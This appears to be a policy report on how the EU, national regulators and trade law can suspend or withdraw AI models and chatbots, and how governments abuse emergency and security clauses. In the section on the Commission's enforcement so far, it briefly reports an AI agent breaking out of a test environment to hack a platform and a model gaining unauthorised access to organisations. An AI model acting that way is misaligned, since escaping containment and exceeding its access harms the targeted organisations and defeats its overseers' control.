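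Article 114(10) of the treaty is an instruction to the EU's lawmakers, so a government cannot suspend a product by citing it alone. The government has to rely on the clause in the particular law, and these clauses differ in their thresholds and deadlines.

### Consumer products and Safety Gate

Most other consumer goods fall under the General Product Safety Regulation (2023/988), which has applied since December 2024. It lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the features that matter for safety, so it can cover a talking toy that runs on a language model. It is a much poorer fit for a chatbot offered only as an online service.

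National authorities take most of the action against dangerous products, and they warn each other through an alert system called Safety Gate. *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026) records 4,671 alerts for 2025, up 13 per cent on 2024 and more than double the number in 2022. Cosmetics and toys made up over half of the alerts. Authorities also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, 35 per cent more than in 2024. These are steps they take after an alert, such as finding the same product in shops in their own country and removing it.

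A record number of EU alerts about dangerous products cannot establish that products are more dangerous than before, because authorities also send more alerts when they check more products. It is better evidence that the alert network works, since one country's discovery regularly leads others to act. Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Record number of dangerous products intercepted by the EU in 2025*, instead presents the third record year in a row as a sign that products arriving in Europe have never been more dangerous.

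Article 28 of the regulation gives the Commission an emergency power to ban, suspend or restrict a product across the EU if the product poses a serious risk, member states disagree significantly about what to do, no other EU law deals with the risk quickly enough, and only an EU-wide measure would be effective. In urgent cases, the Commission can bring the measure into force immediately and consult the national committee afterwards. Under the EU's general rules, such an urgent measure lasts at most six months, and the committee can end it sooner by voting against it.

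An older directive gave the Commission a similar power, but measures against whole types of product expired after a year unless renewed. In March 2009 the Commission used it to ban goods containing dimethyl fumarate, an anti-mould chemical used in sofas and shoes that had severely burned people's skin. It renewed the ban each year until a permanent chemicals rule replaced it in 2012, which is how a temporary measure should end. By contrast, the expiry date became a formality for a 2006 measure requiring child-resistant cigarette lighters, which the Commission extended every year until 2017.

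### A crisis law that keeps goods moving

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (2024/2747) is meant to keep goods moving between member states in a crisis. That is nearly the opposite of stopping a dangerous AI system, though the Act's name suggests it could be used for that. The EU wrote it after the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when member states closed borders and some, including Germany and France, blocked exports of masks to their neighbours. It has applied since 29 May 2026, two weeks before the US order against Anthropic.

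The Act has a vigilance mode for when a crisis threatens and an emergency mode for when one occurs. The Council activates either mode on a proposal from the Commission, for up to six months at a time. In an emergency, the Act limits the restrictions that member states may place on free movement and lets the Commission ask companies to prioritise orders for crucial goods. Companion laws speed up safety approval for products that the crisis makes scarce. None of these measures allows anyone to take a product off the market because it is dangerous.

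If anything, the Act fits a situation in which Europe has lost access to an AI system. Hospitals cut off from a model they relied on might qualify as victims of a supply disruption. Even then, the Act would help little, because the Commission cannot make an American company supply a service that the US government forbids it to export.

### What made the powers quick, and where they failed

The beef ban took a week because the Commission already had the legal power to act, a scientific committee that could meet within two days and a standing group of national officials to consult. Governments also found it easier to accept a ban before all the evidence was in because they knew a common review would follow.

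An alert network spreads mistakes as fast as good information. On 26 May 2011, health officials in Hamburg named Spanish cucumbers as a source of an *E. coli* outbreak that eventually killed about 50 people. Shops and countries stopped buying Spanish vegetables. Within a week, tests showed the bacteria on the cucumbers were a different strain, and investigators later traced the outbreak to sprouts, probably grown from Egyptian fenugreek seeds. The EU paid vegetable growers more than €200 million in compensation, and in July the Commission banned imports of the seeds under Article 53. Amazon's report on Fable 5 caused a comparable overreaction, but nobody compensated Anthropic's customers.

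EU review of national bans failed when the decision was politically unpopular. In March 2009 the Commission proposed making Austria and Hungary lift their bans on MON 810, and the Council rejected the proposals by a large majority. That defeat may explain why the Commission never put a draft decision on Italy's ban to a vote four years later. Because a national ban stays in force until the EU decides, a majority that dislikes a product can protect a badly supported ban by not deciding. A rule that national bans lapse unless the EU confirms them by a set date would prevent this, but it would also end well-founded bans whenever governments failed to agree in time.

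## EU powers to withdraw an AI system or model

Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, a member state's ban on an AI system counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another state objects within three months, and the other states must then restrict the system too. EU food law sets no such deadline. The AI Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to take a model off the EU market.

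The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude Fable 5, and AI systems, meaning the products people use, such as chatbot apps. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended these rules in July 2026. The main enforcement powers have applied since 2 August, a month after Fable 5 came back online.

### National bans on AI systems

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the procedure in Articles 79 to 83. The procedure starts with a national market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. The evaluation has no deadline.

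If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also covers systems that customers already have, for example by disabling them. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. The company must correct the system everywhere in the EU, so if it cooperates, the matter could end within three weeks of the evaluation.

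If the company does not act, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the state and the company and decides within six months of the notification. If it upholds the measure, all member states must restrict the system. If it rejects the measure, the state must lift it. The time limits are shorter for practices that the Act prohibits outright.

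| Stage | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company corrects the system | Up to 15 working days | Up to 15 working days |
| Others may object to the national ban | 3 months | 30 days |
| EU-wide stop if nobody objects | About 113 days | About 51 days |
| Commission decides on an objection | Within 6 months of notification | Within 60 days of notification |
| EU-wide stop if the Commission upholds the ban | About 204 days | About 81 days |

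These totals assume that the authority notifies its ban as soon as the company's deadline passes and that everyone uses all the time allowed. They don't include the time the evaluation takes. The national ban stays in force during the deliberations, so the slow part is extending it to the rest of the EU.

Articles 80, 82 and 83 cover special cases. Under Article 80, an authority can challenge a company that has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. High-risk systems are used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or as safety parts of regulated products. Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The Commission then reviews the national measure "without undue delay", though the Act sets no deadline. Article 83 covers missing paperwork and safety marks.

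The bigger problem for now is finding a breach. The July amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, an authority can rely on little except the bans on certain practices and the transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. A chatbot that explained how to make a virus would probably breach neither, and Article 82 covers only high-risk systems.

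The EU has closed this gap for one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibited practices have included AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general-purpose tools if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. If Grok again produced the images that led Indonesia and Malaysia to block it, the EU would have a clear ground to act.

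### The AI Office takes over the large chatbots

However, a national authority could not use that ground against Grok. The July amendments made the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, the only supervisor of systems built into very large online platforms, as Grok is built into X. They did the same for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. There are exceptions, such as AI that controls critical infrastructure.

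If the German authority finds a danger in ChatGPT, it can therefore only ask the AI Office to look into it. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The change avoids 27 separate investigations of the same product, but it also prevents any member state from using the AI Act to stop one of these chatbots on its own while the Office is still considering the case.

The AI Office has more powers than a national authority. It can order a company to explain its system and keep its records, make a company's commitments binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. It can also withdraw or recall a system after notifying the national authority concerned.

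The AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before it formally finds a breach, but it may be able to order an urgent withdrawal without sending them first. The amending regulation's preamble lists the ordinary corrective powers of product-safety authorities among those the Office can use directly. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment, but an authority may act first in an emergency and hear the company afterwards. In principle, the Office could therefore stop a chatbot within days if it could show a breach.

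Parliament adopted these changes on 16 June 2026, four days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The timing was a coincidence, since negotiators had settled the text by mid-May.

### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. A case can begin when the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, alerts the Office that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The Office can also open a case itself. It may request documents under Article 91, and it may evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of national representatives.

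*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission, when it evaluates a model, to demand the model's weights, its source code, the servers it runs on and every level of access that the developer's staff have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are testing.

The AI Office may then open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk (a large-scale risk of the kind the Act associates with the most capable models), the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Otherwise, the Commission can request under Article 93 that the developer comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act sets no fixed time limit for any of these steps.

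Under Article 101, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for developers that withhold information, but under the amended text the 3 per cent ceiling applies to them as well.

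In practice, only the threat of a fine makes a request binding. The Act provides for daily penalties in the case of AI systems, but it does not clearly do so for a developer that keeps its model on sale. The Commission also has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it can impose the fine. A rich developer that expected to earn more than the fine could keep selling its model for months.

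Article 93 does not clearly require the Commission to finish an evaluation before it requests a withdrawal. All requests must be "necessary and appropriate", but only requests to reduce a systemic risk also require an evaluation. The Commission could therefore request a withdrawal immediately, though it would normally follow the escalating sequence that Christoph describes. A developer would reply that a withdrawal cannot require less evidence than a milder measure, and a court might well agree unless the danger was acute.

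### Interim measures

The Commission has since given itself a more explicit emergency power. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, against the model's developer before it opens proceedings. It can do so only in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and only if it has found a prima facie infringement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on 10 August 2026.

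PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) shows that the March 2026 draft already included this power. In the final version, the Commission kept the interim measures but gave developers 21 days instead of 14 to reply to preliminary findings.

The power is open to legal challenge because it does not come from the AI Act, which mentions no interim measures against models. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation, relying on two of the Act's articles that let it set detailed rules for evaluations and fining procedures. EU law does not allow an implementing regulation to add new powers to the law it implements, and a developer could argue that this one does so by letting the Commission order a model offline before any proceedings. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already lets it have a model withdrawn, so the regulation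 only settles when it can do so.

Even a valid order for interim measures would be somewhat awkward to enforce, because Article 101 does not list disobeying one as a ground for a fine. The Commission would have to treat the order as an Article 93 measure or fine the developer for the underlying infringement.

### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026, no source had reported a withdrawal, recall or interim measure under the Act. The Commission had begun by requesting information from companies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that requests about safety, security and copyright went to more than 30 companies on 1 September.

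The first serious test came from incidents in the summer, when an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent them formal requests.

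Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). One obvious reason for doubt is that the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission could reply that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which is arguably what happened once the agents got out. If the companies are right that the Act does not apply, the EU has no power under it over a dangerous model that a laboratory uses only internally, even when the model attacks a European company.

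The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal compliance dialogues as the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these dialogues fall short.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, has two emergency powers that might reach an AI service sooner. Both apply to very large platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X qualifies, and the law covers its Grok chatbot as part of the platform. ChatGPT's search function had passed the threshold by 2025.

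Article 36 of the Digital Services Act covers crises that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU. On the recommendation of a board of national regulators, the Commission can require the platforms to assess how their services contribute to the threat and to take measures against it. The requirement can last up to three months and be extended once by three months. The platform chooses the measures, so the Commission could require a company to respond to a wave of AI-assisted attacks but not to switch off its chatbot.

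Article 70 is stronger. Under it, the Commission can order interim measures if users risk serious damage and there is, at first sight, an infringement. This power is in the law itself, unlike the one over AI models. In April 2024 the Commission threatened to use it against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos, and TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. TikTok then promised to keep the rewards out of the EU, and the Commission made that promise binding.

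That is the quickest EU intervention against a digital product so far, though it removed only one feature. The Commission was slower to act on Grok. It opened proceedings against X over Grok's sexual images on 26 January 2026, three days after Malaysia had lifted its block on Grok.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Regulators have stopped a chatbot faster under data protection law than under any other European law. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets a national authority ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot cannot run without processing what its users type, so such a ban effectively suspends the chatbot.

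On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued such an order against OpenAI. The authority's president signed it as an urgent measure without waiting for the full board to meet. Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. The order gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and OpenAI blocked Italian users within a day.

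On 11 April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to the use of their data for training, offer ways to correct or delete false information, ask users their age, and plan a stronger age check for later. It met enough of these conditions to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April. Within 12 days OpenAI knew what it had to do, which made the process for ending this suspension the clearest for any AI system so far.

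In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the penalty in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By the time the court ruled on the fine, the earlier suspension had been over for years and had achieved most of what the authority wanted.

OpenAI had blocked its own users, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did not accept that the Italian authority had any power over it. On 28 January 2025 the authority asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them, and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this answer completely insufficient and on 30 January banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, with immediate effect and no end date. The app had already disappeared from the Italian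 app stores, but people who had installed it or used the website could often still reach the service.

The Italian authority could act alone in both cases because neither company had an establishment in the EU. OpenAI has since moved responsibility for its European users' data to an Irish subsidiary, and Anthropic has one too, so the Irish regulator now takes the lead on both companies. Another country's authority can still act in an emergency under Article 66 of the data protection regulation, but only on its own territory and for at most three months.

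A national data protection authority can then ask the European Data Protection Board to extend its measure to the whole European Economic Area. Norway's authority did this after it banned Meta in July 2023 from using personal data for targeted advertising, and the board extended the ban 15 weeks later. An uncontested ban under the AI Act takes about as long to spread to other countries.

The authority must also find a breach of data protection rules. A chatbot may follow those rules and still help its users attack a hospital, so the law covers that danger only when there also happens to be a data protection breach.

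### Whether the EU could have matched the June order

In June 2026 the Commission could not yet use any of its formal powers over models. Since August it has, in theory, been able to act almost as quickly as Lutnick did. It could request the withdrawal of a model under Article 93 or order an interim measure, hear the developer afterwards because of the urgency, and deliver its decision the same day. Developers can block users by country within hours, as OpenAI showed in 2023, and an EU order would not require them to sort customers by nationality.

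It probably would not act that fast. Christoph says the unit that supervises the most capable models is small and cites a recommendation to increase it to at least 160 people by 2030. Months after the summer incidents, the AI Office was still requesting documents. An interim measure also requires an apparent infringement, whereas Lutnick did not have to find that Anthropic had broken any rule. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but one jailbreak after thousands of hours of testing hardly shows that Anthropic had neglected that duty.

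That requirement would have been useful in the June case, because the evidence turned out to be weaker than officials thought. But it would hinder the Commission if a model were plainly dangerous even though its developer had complied with the Act. The Commission would then have to rely on Article 93 and defend the withdrawal as necessary and appropriate.

The EU's approach is also easier to defend under trade law. The Act applies to every developer that sells in the EU, and a suspended model can return once it meets the requirements, so a withdrawal would look like enforcing a standard. That defence would weaken if the EU took no action over a comparable flaw in a model from the French developer Mistral.

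### Models hosted abroad and open weights

The AI Act covers any provider that places a system or model on the EU market, wherever it is based. This works well against companies with European customers, offices or assets to lose, but badly against a company that ignores EU regulators, as DeepSeek ignored the Italian authorities. For AI systems, the general regulation on market surveillance lets authorities order internet providers or other intermediaries to restrict access to a website if nothing else would remove a serious risk. The AI Office now has this power too. The Act gives it no equivalent for models, so to restrict access to a foreign chatbot, the Office would have to treat it as a system and look for a breach of the rules on systems.

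Regulators can also try to restrict an AI system through app stores. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it. Removal would not have affected the DeepSeek website.

Models with open weights are much harder to stop. The Commission can request that a developer withdraw its model, and sites that host copies may delete them, but copies already downloaded remain in use. The Act defines recall only for AI systems. It means getting them returned, taking them out of service or disabling them, and a developer can do none of these to a model that somebody else runs. The Act also does not apply to people who use AI systems privately.

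The EU can still act against businesses that build products on the model. When one company develops the model and another the product, the national authorities remain in charge, and each product needs its own Article 79 procedure. There is a further delay for older models, because developers have until August 2027 to bring those released before August 2025 into line with the Act. These include DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, the model behind the surge of downloads that alarmed the Italian authority.

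## How emergency clauses are abused and what holds them in check

A government that can take an AI model offline within hours can use that power to protect the public, but also to favour its own companies or win concessions from another state. Trade negotiators have feared this kind of abuse since they wrote the GATT, although states were restrained at first. Pinchis-Paulsen's *The Making of the GATT Security Exception* quotes a 1958 US memo noting that no state had yet invoked the exception for an emergency in international relations, despite the Berlin airlift, the Korean War and the Suez crisis.

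Abuse is hard to prove because governments rarely admit to it. The best evidence is usually whom a measure covers and what the government accepts in return for lifting it.

### Protection presented as security

In November 1975 Sweden set quotas on imported shoes under the security exception, arguing that domestic production had fallen so far that the country might run short in a war. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article, reports that many other GATT members doubted this justification and complained that Sweden had offered no detailed economic case and no end date. Sweden lifted the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in July 1977.

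The Swedish argument had some substance, since a neutral country still needs boots when a war cuts it off from its suppliers. But the industry had wanted protection for years. The British Embassy in Stockholm (1969) reported that the company making about 80 per cent of Sweden's rubber, textile and plastic footwear was asking for limits on cheap Asian imports, while admitting that the imports were not injuring it. That admission would have weakened the case for a safeguard, but the security exception does not require injury.

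Swedish officials made the same defence argument about clothing in talks with Hong Kong around 1970. A Hong Kong negotiator pointed out that developing countries supplied only 34 per cent of Sweden's imported garments, so a government worried about wartime production would have to limit the other imports too.

The US steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018 fail a similar test. Jim Mattis, then the defense secretary, had written that the military needed only about 3 per cent of American production of each metal. The tariffs nevertheless covered Canada, a military ally and the largest foreign supplier. In June 2018 President Trump wrote on Twitter that the tariffs were a response to Canada's 270 per cent duties on dairy products. WTO panels rejected the security defence in 2022, and in June 2025 the United States raised the steel tariff from 25 to 50 per cent.

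### A fifty-year emergency

On 2 April 2025 Trump declared a national emergency over the US trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10 per cent on goods from almost every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The United States has run a trade deficit every year since 1976, and Trump's order described its deficits as "large and persistent". A deficit that old may well be harmful, but Congress had decades to deal with it, so there was little reason to bypass Congress.

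When China complained at the WTO, the United States replied that the tariffs concerned national security and that no panel may review such matters. In 2025, USTR stated the same view of all measures under Article XXI.

Small businesses and a group of states had more success in the US courts. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, reports that on 20 February 2026 the justices ruled six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs, because a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The majority therefore did not have to decide whether the deficit was an emergency. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that, on the government's reading, no court could have reviewed that question.

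The tariffs had stayed in force during the appeals, and importers had paid an estimated $200 billion or more. The Court left open whether and how the government must refund this money. The government then ended these tariffs, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes, and turned to the Section 122 surcharge.

The ruling offers little protection against an abusive AI suspension, because the act also lets a president "prevent or prohibit" exports and the Court did not limit that power. A president who declared an emergency over a model could still use the act to cut off foreign users if the threat came largely from abroad.

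### Security as bargaining material

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, warned that the ruling could unsettle trade deals worth trillions of dollars, because the tariffs had helped bring them about. He meant this as a reason for caution, but his warning also confirms that the government had used an emergency power as leverage.

One of those deals led the European Union to invoke security in turn. In July 2025 the United States agreed to cap its tariffs on most EU goods at 15 per cent, and the EU promised to drop its own tariffs on American industrial goods. A tariff cut for one country alone breaches the most-favoured-nation duty unless an exception applies. When the European Parliament voted on the legislation for the EU's cuts in March 2026, it added a recital calling them "duly justified under Article XXI". Parliament reasoned that Russia's war in Ukraine made the partnership with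 Washington imperative.

In the IELP Blog's *European Parliament Cites GATT Article XXI as Justification for Trade Deal*, the trade lawyer Simon Lester doubts that a panel would accept this justification. The war is a real emergency, but the EU would have to show that cutting tariffs plausibly protects it from Russia. Parliament wrote that such measures should be proportionate and time-limited and should not set a precedent. Lester doubts that this disclaimer would work. His doubt seems justified, because if pleasing a powerful ally counts as a security measure, a state could defend almost any favour to that ally.

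China has also bargained with security measures. In October 2025 it announced wider export controls on rare earths, citing national security, and a few weeks later it suspended them for a year as part of a truce with Trump. In August 2025 the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. These payments do not reduce any risk the sales pose to national security.

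### Emergencies that outlast their cause

Sweden's shoe quotas lasted about 20 months, but declared emergencies often last much longer. The Congressional Research Service counted 69 national emergencies declared under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act by January 2024, 39 of them still in force, and found that they often last nearly a decade. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students had taken American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents kept renewing the emergency, which now supports sanctions over other disputes with Iran.

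A long emergency is not necessarily an abuse, since some threats, such as North Korea's nuclear weapons, last for decades. But a US emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, and judging by the figures, renewal seems to have become routine.

### Panels and good faith

The United States lost all five panel rulings on its security measures in 2022 and complied with none of them. Hrynkiv's *Legal and Policy Responses to National Security Measures in International Economic Law* notes that it instead settled with the EU, Mexico and Canada outside the WTO. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *WTO Reform Should Include Clarification of National Security Exception, U.S. Says* explains that the American appeals into the void kept the reports from being adopted, so the winners could not ask the WTO to authorise retaliation. The American tariffs therefore stayed, as did the tariffs that other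 countries had already imposed in response.

The duty of good faith has done even less to prevent abuse. A panel has used it against a state only once, over Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

Strict review may encourage harsher measures. The panel in the Hong Kong labelling case found no emergency partly because the United States had not broken off relations with China. Maruyama and Wolff (2023), in *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*, object that a more aggressive American response might have passed the test that the labelling rule failed. A contributor to the IELP Blog's *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024) adds that a government could cut economic ties to prove its case and restore them years later. The logic is sound, but neither work gives an example of a government that escalated for this reason. Few governments would damage a major trading relationship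 to improve their chances before a panel whose ruling they can ignore.

### Domestic courts

A domestic court, unlike a WTO panel, can make its own government stop a trade measure. The ruling on the emergency tariffs is the clearest case, although it took more than ten months. But US judges usually ask whether a statute gives the president the power to act, not whether the president's reason was genuine. In August 2018 Trump doubled the tariff on Turkish steel to 50 per cent during a quarrel over a detained American pastor. An importer challenged the increase and won in the trade court, but a federal appeals court reversed that judgment in 2021.

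Judge Rita Lin's ruling for Anthropic in August 2026 is a rare exception because she examined the Pentagon's motive. It came six months after the first disputed measure.

### Notification

In 1982 the European Community and others banned imports from Argentina during the Falklands War. The Community told GATT members that the security exception required "neither notification, justification nor approval". Argentina and several other states objected, and that November the members decided a state using the exception should inform the rest to the fullest extent possible. They also affirmed that affected states keep their full rights, but did not settle whether a panel may review such measures.

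Members neglect even routine notifications. *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, a United States paper of March 2026, cites figures showing that 113 of the WTO's 166 members had not submitted their 2025 subsidy reports by the end of that year. The United States proposed that members who still fail to notify after a warning should lose something concrete, and that anyone harmed by an unreported measure should be able to respond immediately and proportionately.

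Hrynkiv would apply similar discipline to security measures. A state would have to notify the measure, though it could do so afterwards if the matter was urgent, and show that its domestic procedure had really dealt with a security threat. Unlike a state imposing a safeguard, it would not have to publish an investigation report. A WTO committee on security would then periodically review whether the measure was still needed. This would suit AI suspensions, because a government could explain what kind of danger it saw without revealing how to exploit it. Hrynkiv admits that governments with something to hide have little incentive to design such procedures honestly.

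### Treating the steel tariffs as disguised safeguards

In 2018 several countries hit by the steel tariffs retaliated without waiting for a ruling. The EU argued that the tariffs were really safeguards, whatever the US called them, because they protected an industry from imports, and that it was therefore entitled to rebalance. That June it put duties on €2.8 billion of American goods, including bourbon, jeans and motorcycles. Canada, Mexico, China, Turkey and others also retaliated.

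Retaliation had more effect than litigation. Washington lifted the tariffs on Canada and Mexico in 2019 and from 2022 let in a fixed amount of European metal free of the extra duty. In exchange, its partners suspended their own duties. But Trump restored the full tariffs in March 2025, and the EU prepared a new list of duties, then suspended it during negotiations.

The legal argument also failed when a WTO panel ruled against Turkey's retaliation in December 2023. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023) quotes a US spokesperson who welcomed the finding that Turkey had used "retaliatory tariffs disguised as safeguard measures". WTO panels have now rejected both the American excuse for the tariffs and the main legal basis for retaliating against them. Retaliation without a legal basis works only for large economies, because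 a small country that taxed imports from the US would mostly raise prices for its own people.

### Paying for harm without judging the motive

A non-violation complaint is meant to solve this problem. The complaining state only has to show that a measure, lawful or not, has taken away a benefit the state could reasonably expect from a trade promise. If it wins, the other state does not have to withdraw the measure but should offer some adjustment, such as lower tariffs elsewhere.

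According to Maruyama and Wolff, the American delegate John Leddy promised Australia this redress in 1947. They point out that he ruled out any claim that a security measure violated the agreement, and that a working party drew the same distinction in January 1948.

In practice the remedy has been almost useless. No state has won a non-violation complaint since the WTO opened in 1995. The United States lost the best-known one in 1998. It argued that Japanese distribution rules kept Kodak film out of shops, but it could not show that the rules had upset the competitive position Japan's tariff cuts had led it to expect.

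The remedy would be weaker still for an AI cut-off like the one of June 2026. Under the GATS, a non-violation complaint must concern a benefit expected under the other state's specific commitment. No American commitment covers supply to customers abroad, so a country that lost access to Fable 5 could not claim to have lost such a benefit. If an importing state blocked a foreign chatbot in a sector it had opened, the developer's government could at least bring the complaint.

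### What governments and scholars propose

In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed that each WTO member should decide for itself whether a security emergency exists, and that a panel should only note the claim. In exchange, harmed states would have an easier route to compensation. Under the terms reproduced in the IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024), the harmed state would agree not to challenge the security claim, and the state that invoked security would agree not to contest the non-violation complaint, as long as the harmed state had not already retaliated. An arbitrator would then calculate the loss, and the harmed state could raise tariffs by that amount. Lester thought that this answered the main objections to non-violation complaints, but wondered whether the United States, which invokes security so often, was ready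 for all the arbitrations.

Under the Trump administration's March 2026 paper (WT/GC/W/998), panels would still only note a security claim, but the section on security offers harmed states nothing in return. In the IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, Lester asks whether the compensation scheme is still under consideration.

The United States argues against review on the grounds that no government will withdraw a measure it believes necessary for its security just because a trade panel disagrees, and the record since 2022 supports this. It also points out that many states, including close allies, have signed regional agreements that leave such judgements to governments. However, many sham measures would be easier to drop than real ones, and ending review without providing for compensation would remove the main legal consequence of imposing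 either. The December 2024 version is clearly better for this reason.

The *EU Submission on WTO Reform*, from January 2026, takes a different approach and proposes no change to the security exceptions. It calls for binding dispute settlement but leaves that out of its work programme until "the conditions are right". In the meantime, panels could keep reviewing security claims, and losing governments could keep blocking the rulings by appealing to an Appellate Body that can't hear cases. In a later paper, the EU asks whether the exceptions to most-favoured-nation treatment leave enough room for economic security. This suggests that it may also want more freedom to act, which would fit the Parliament's recital.

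China defends panel review of security exceptions. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, compares the American, European and Chinese papers and quotes China's warning from February that "abuse of security exceptions" is eroding the system. China wants a working dispute system for all members. Its own rare earth controls make its call for restraint awkward, but it has offered to let panels judge such measures. The United States wants an authoritative interpretation of the treaties, which needs the support of three quarters of the members and in practice usually everyone's consent. China's opposition therefore probably rules it out for now.

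Maruyama and Wolff, both former senior American trade officials, propose a quicker arrangement. A state could invoke the security exception without review, but if it did not agree on compensation with the states it harmed within about 60 days, each of them could withdraw benefits of equal value without anyone's permission. The invoking state could go to a panel only to argue that the response was too large. Willing governments could adopt this among themselves, much as some WTO members replaced the Appellate Body with the MPIA.

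They expect automatic costs to discourage sham claims better than three to five years of litigation. The likely weakness is that economies differ in size. The United States could absorb retaliation from most small countries, whereas a small country that blocked an American product for good reason might not be able to afford the response.

### How a government could abuse an AI suspension

Suppose South Korea suspended an American chatbot over a flaw that a Korean chatbot shared. It would probably lose under the general exceptions for treating the two differently, so it would have a strong reason to plead national security instead, where no rule against such discrimination applies. That choice of clause would be a warning sign of abuse. Rebalancing would work fairly well here, because an arbitrator could count the American developer's lost sales, and the United States is large enough to respond.

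Trade remedies do little when a government punishes one of its own companies. Foreign customers lose a service, but the company has no claim at the WTO and its government will not complain against itself. Only domestic courts can help, but the June order, whose motive is still in doubt, ended before one could rule on it. A company that needs a licence from the officials it would be suing also has a strong reason to accept terms that go beyond fixing the flaw, as Anthropic did. A government could therefore use a short suspension to win lasting concessions from a company it disliked.

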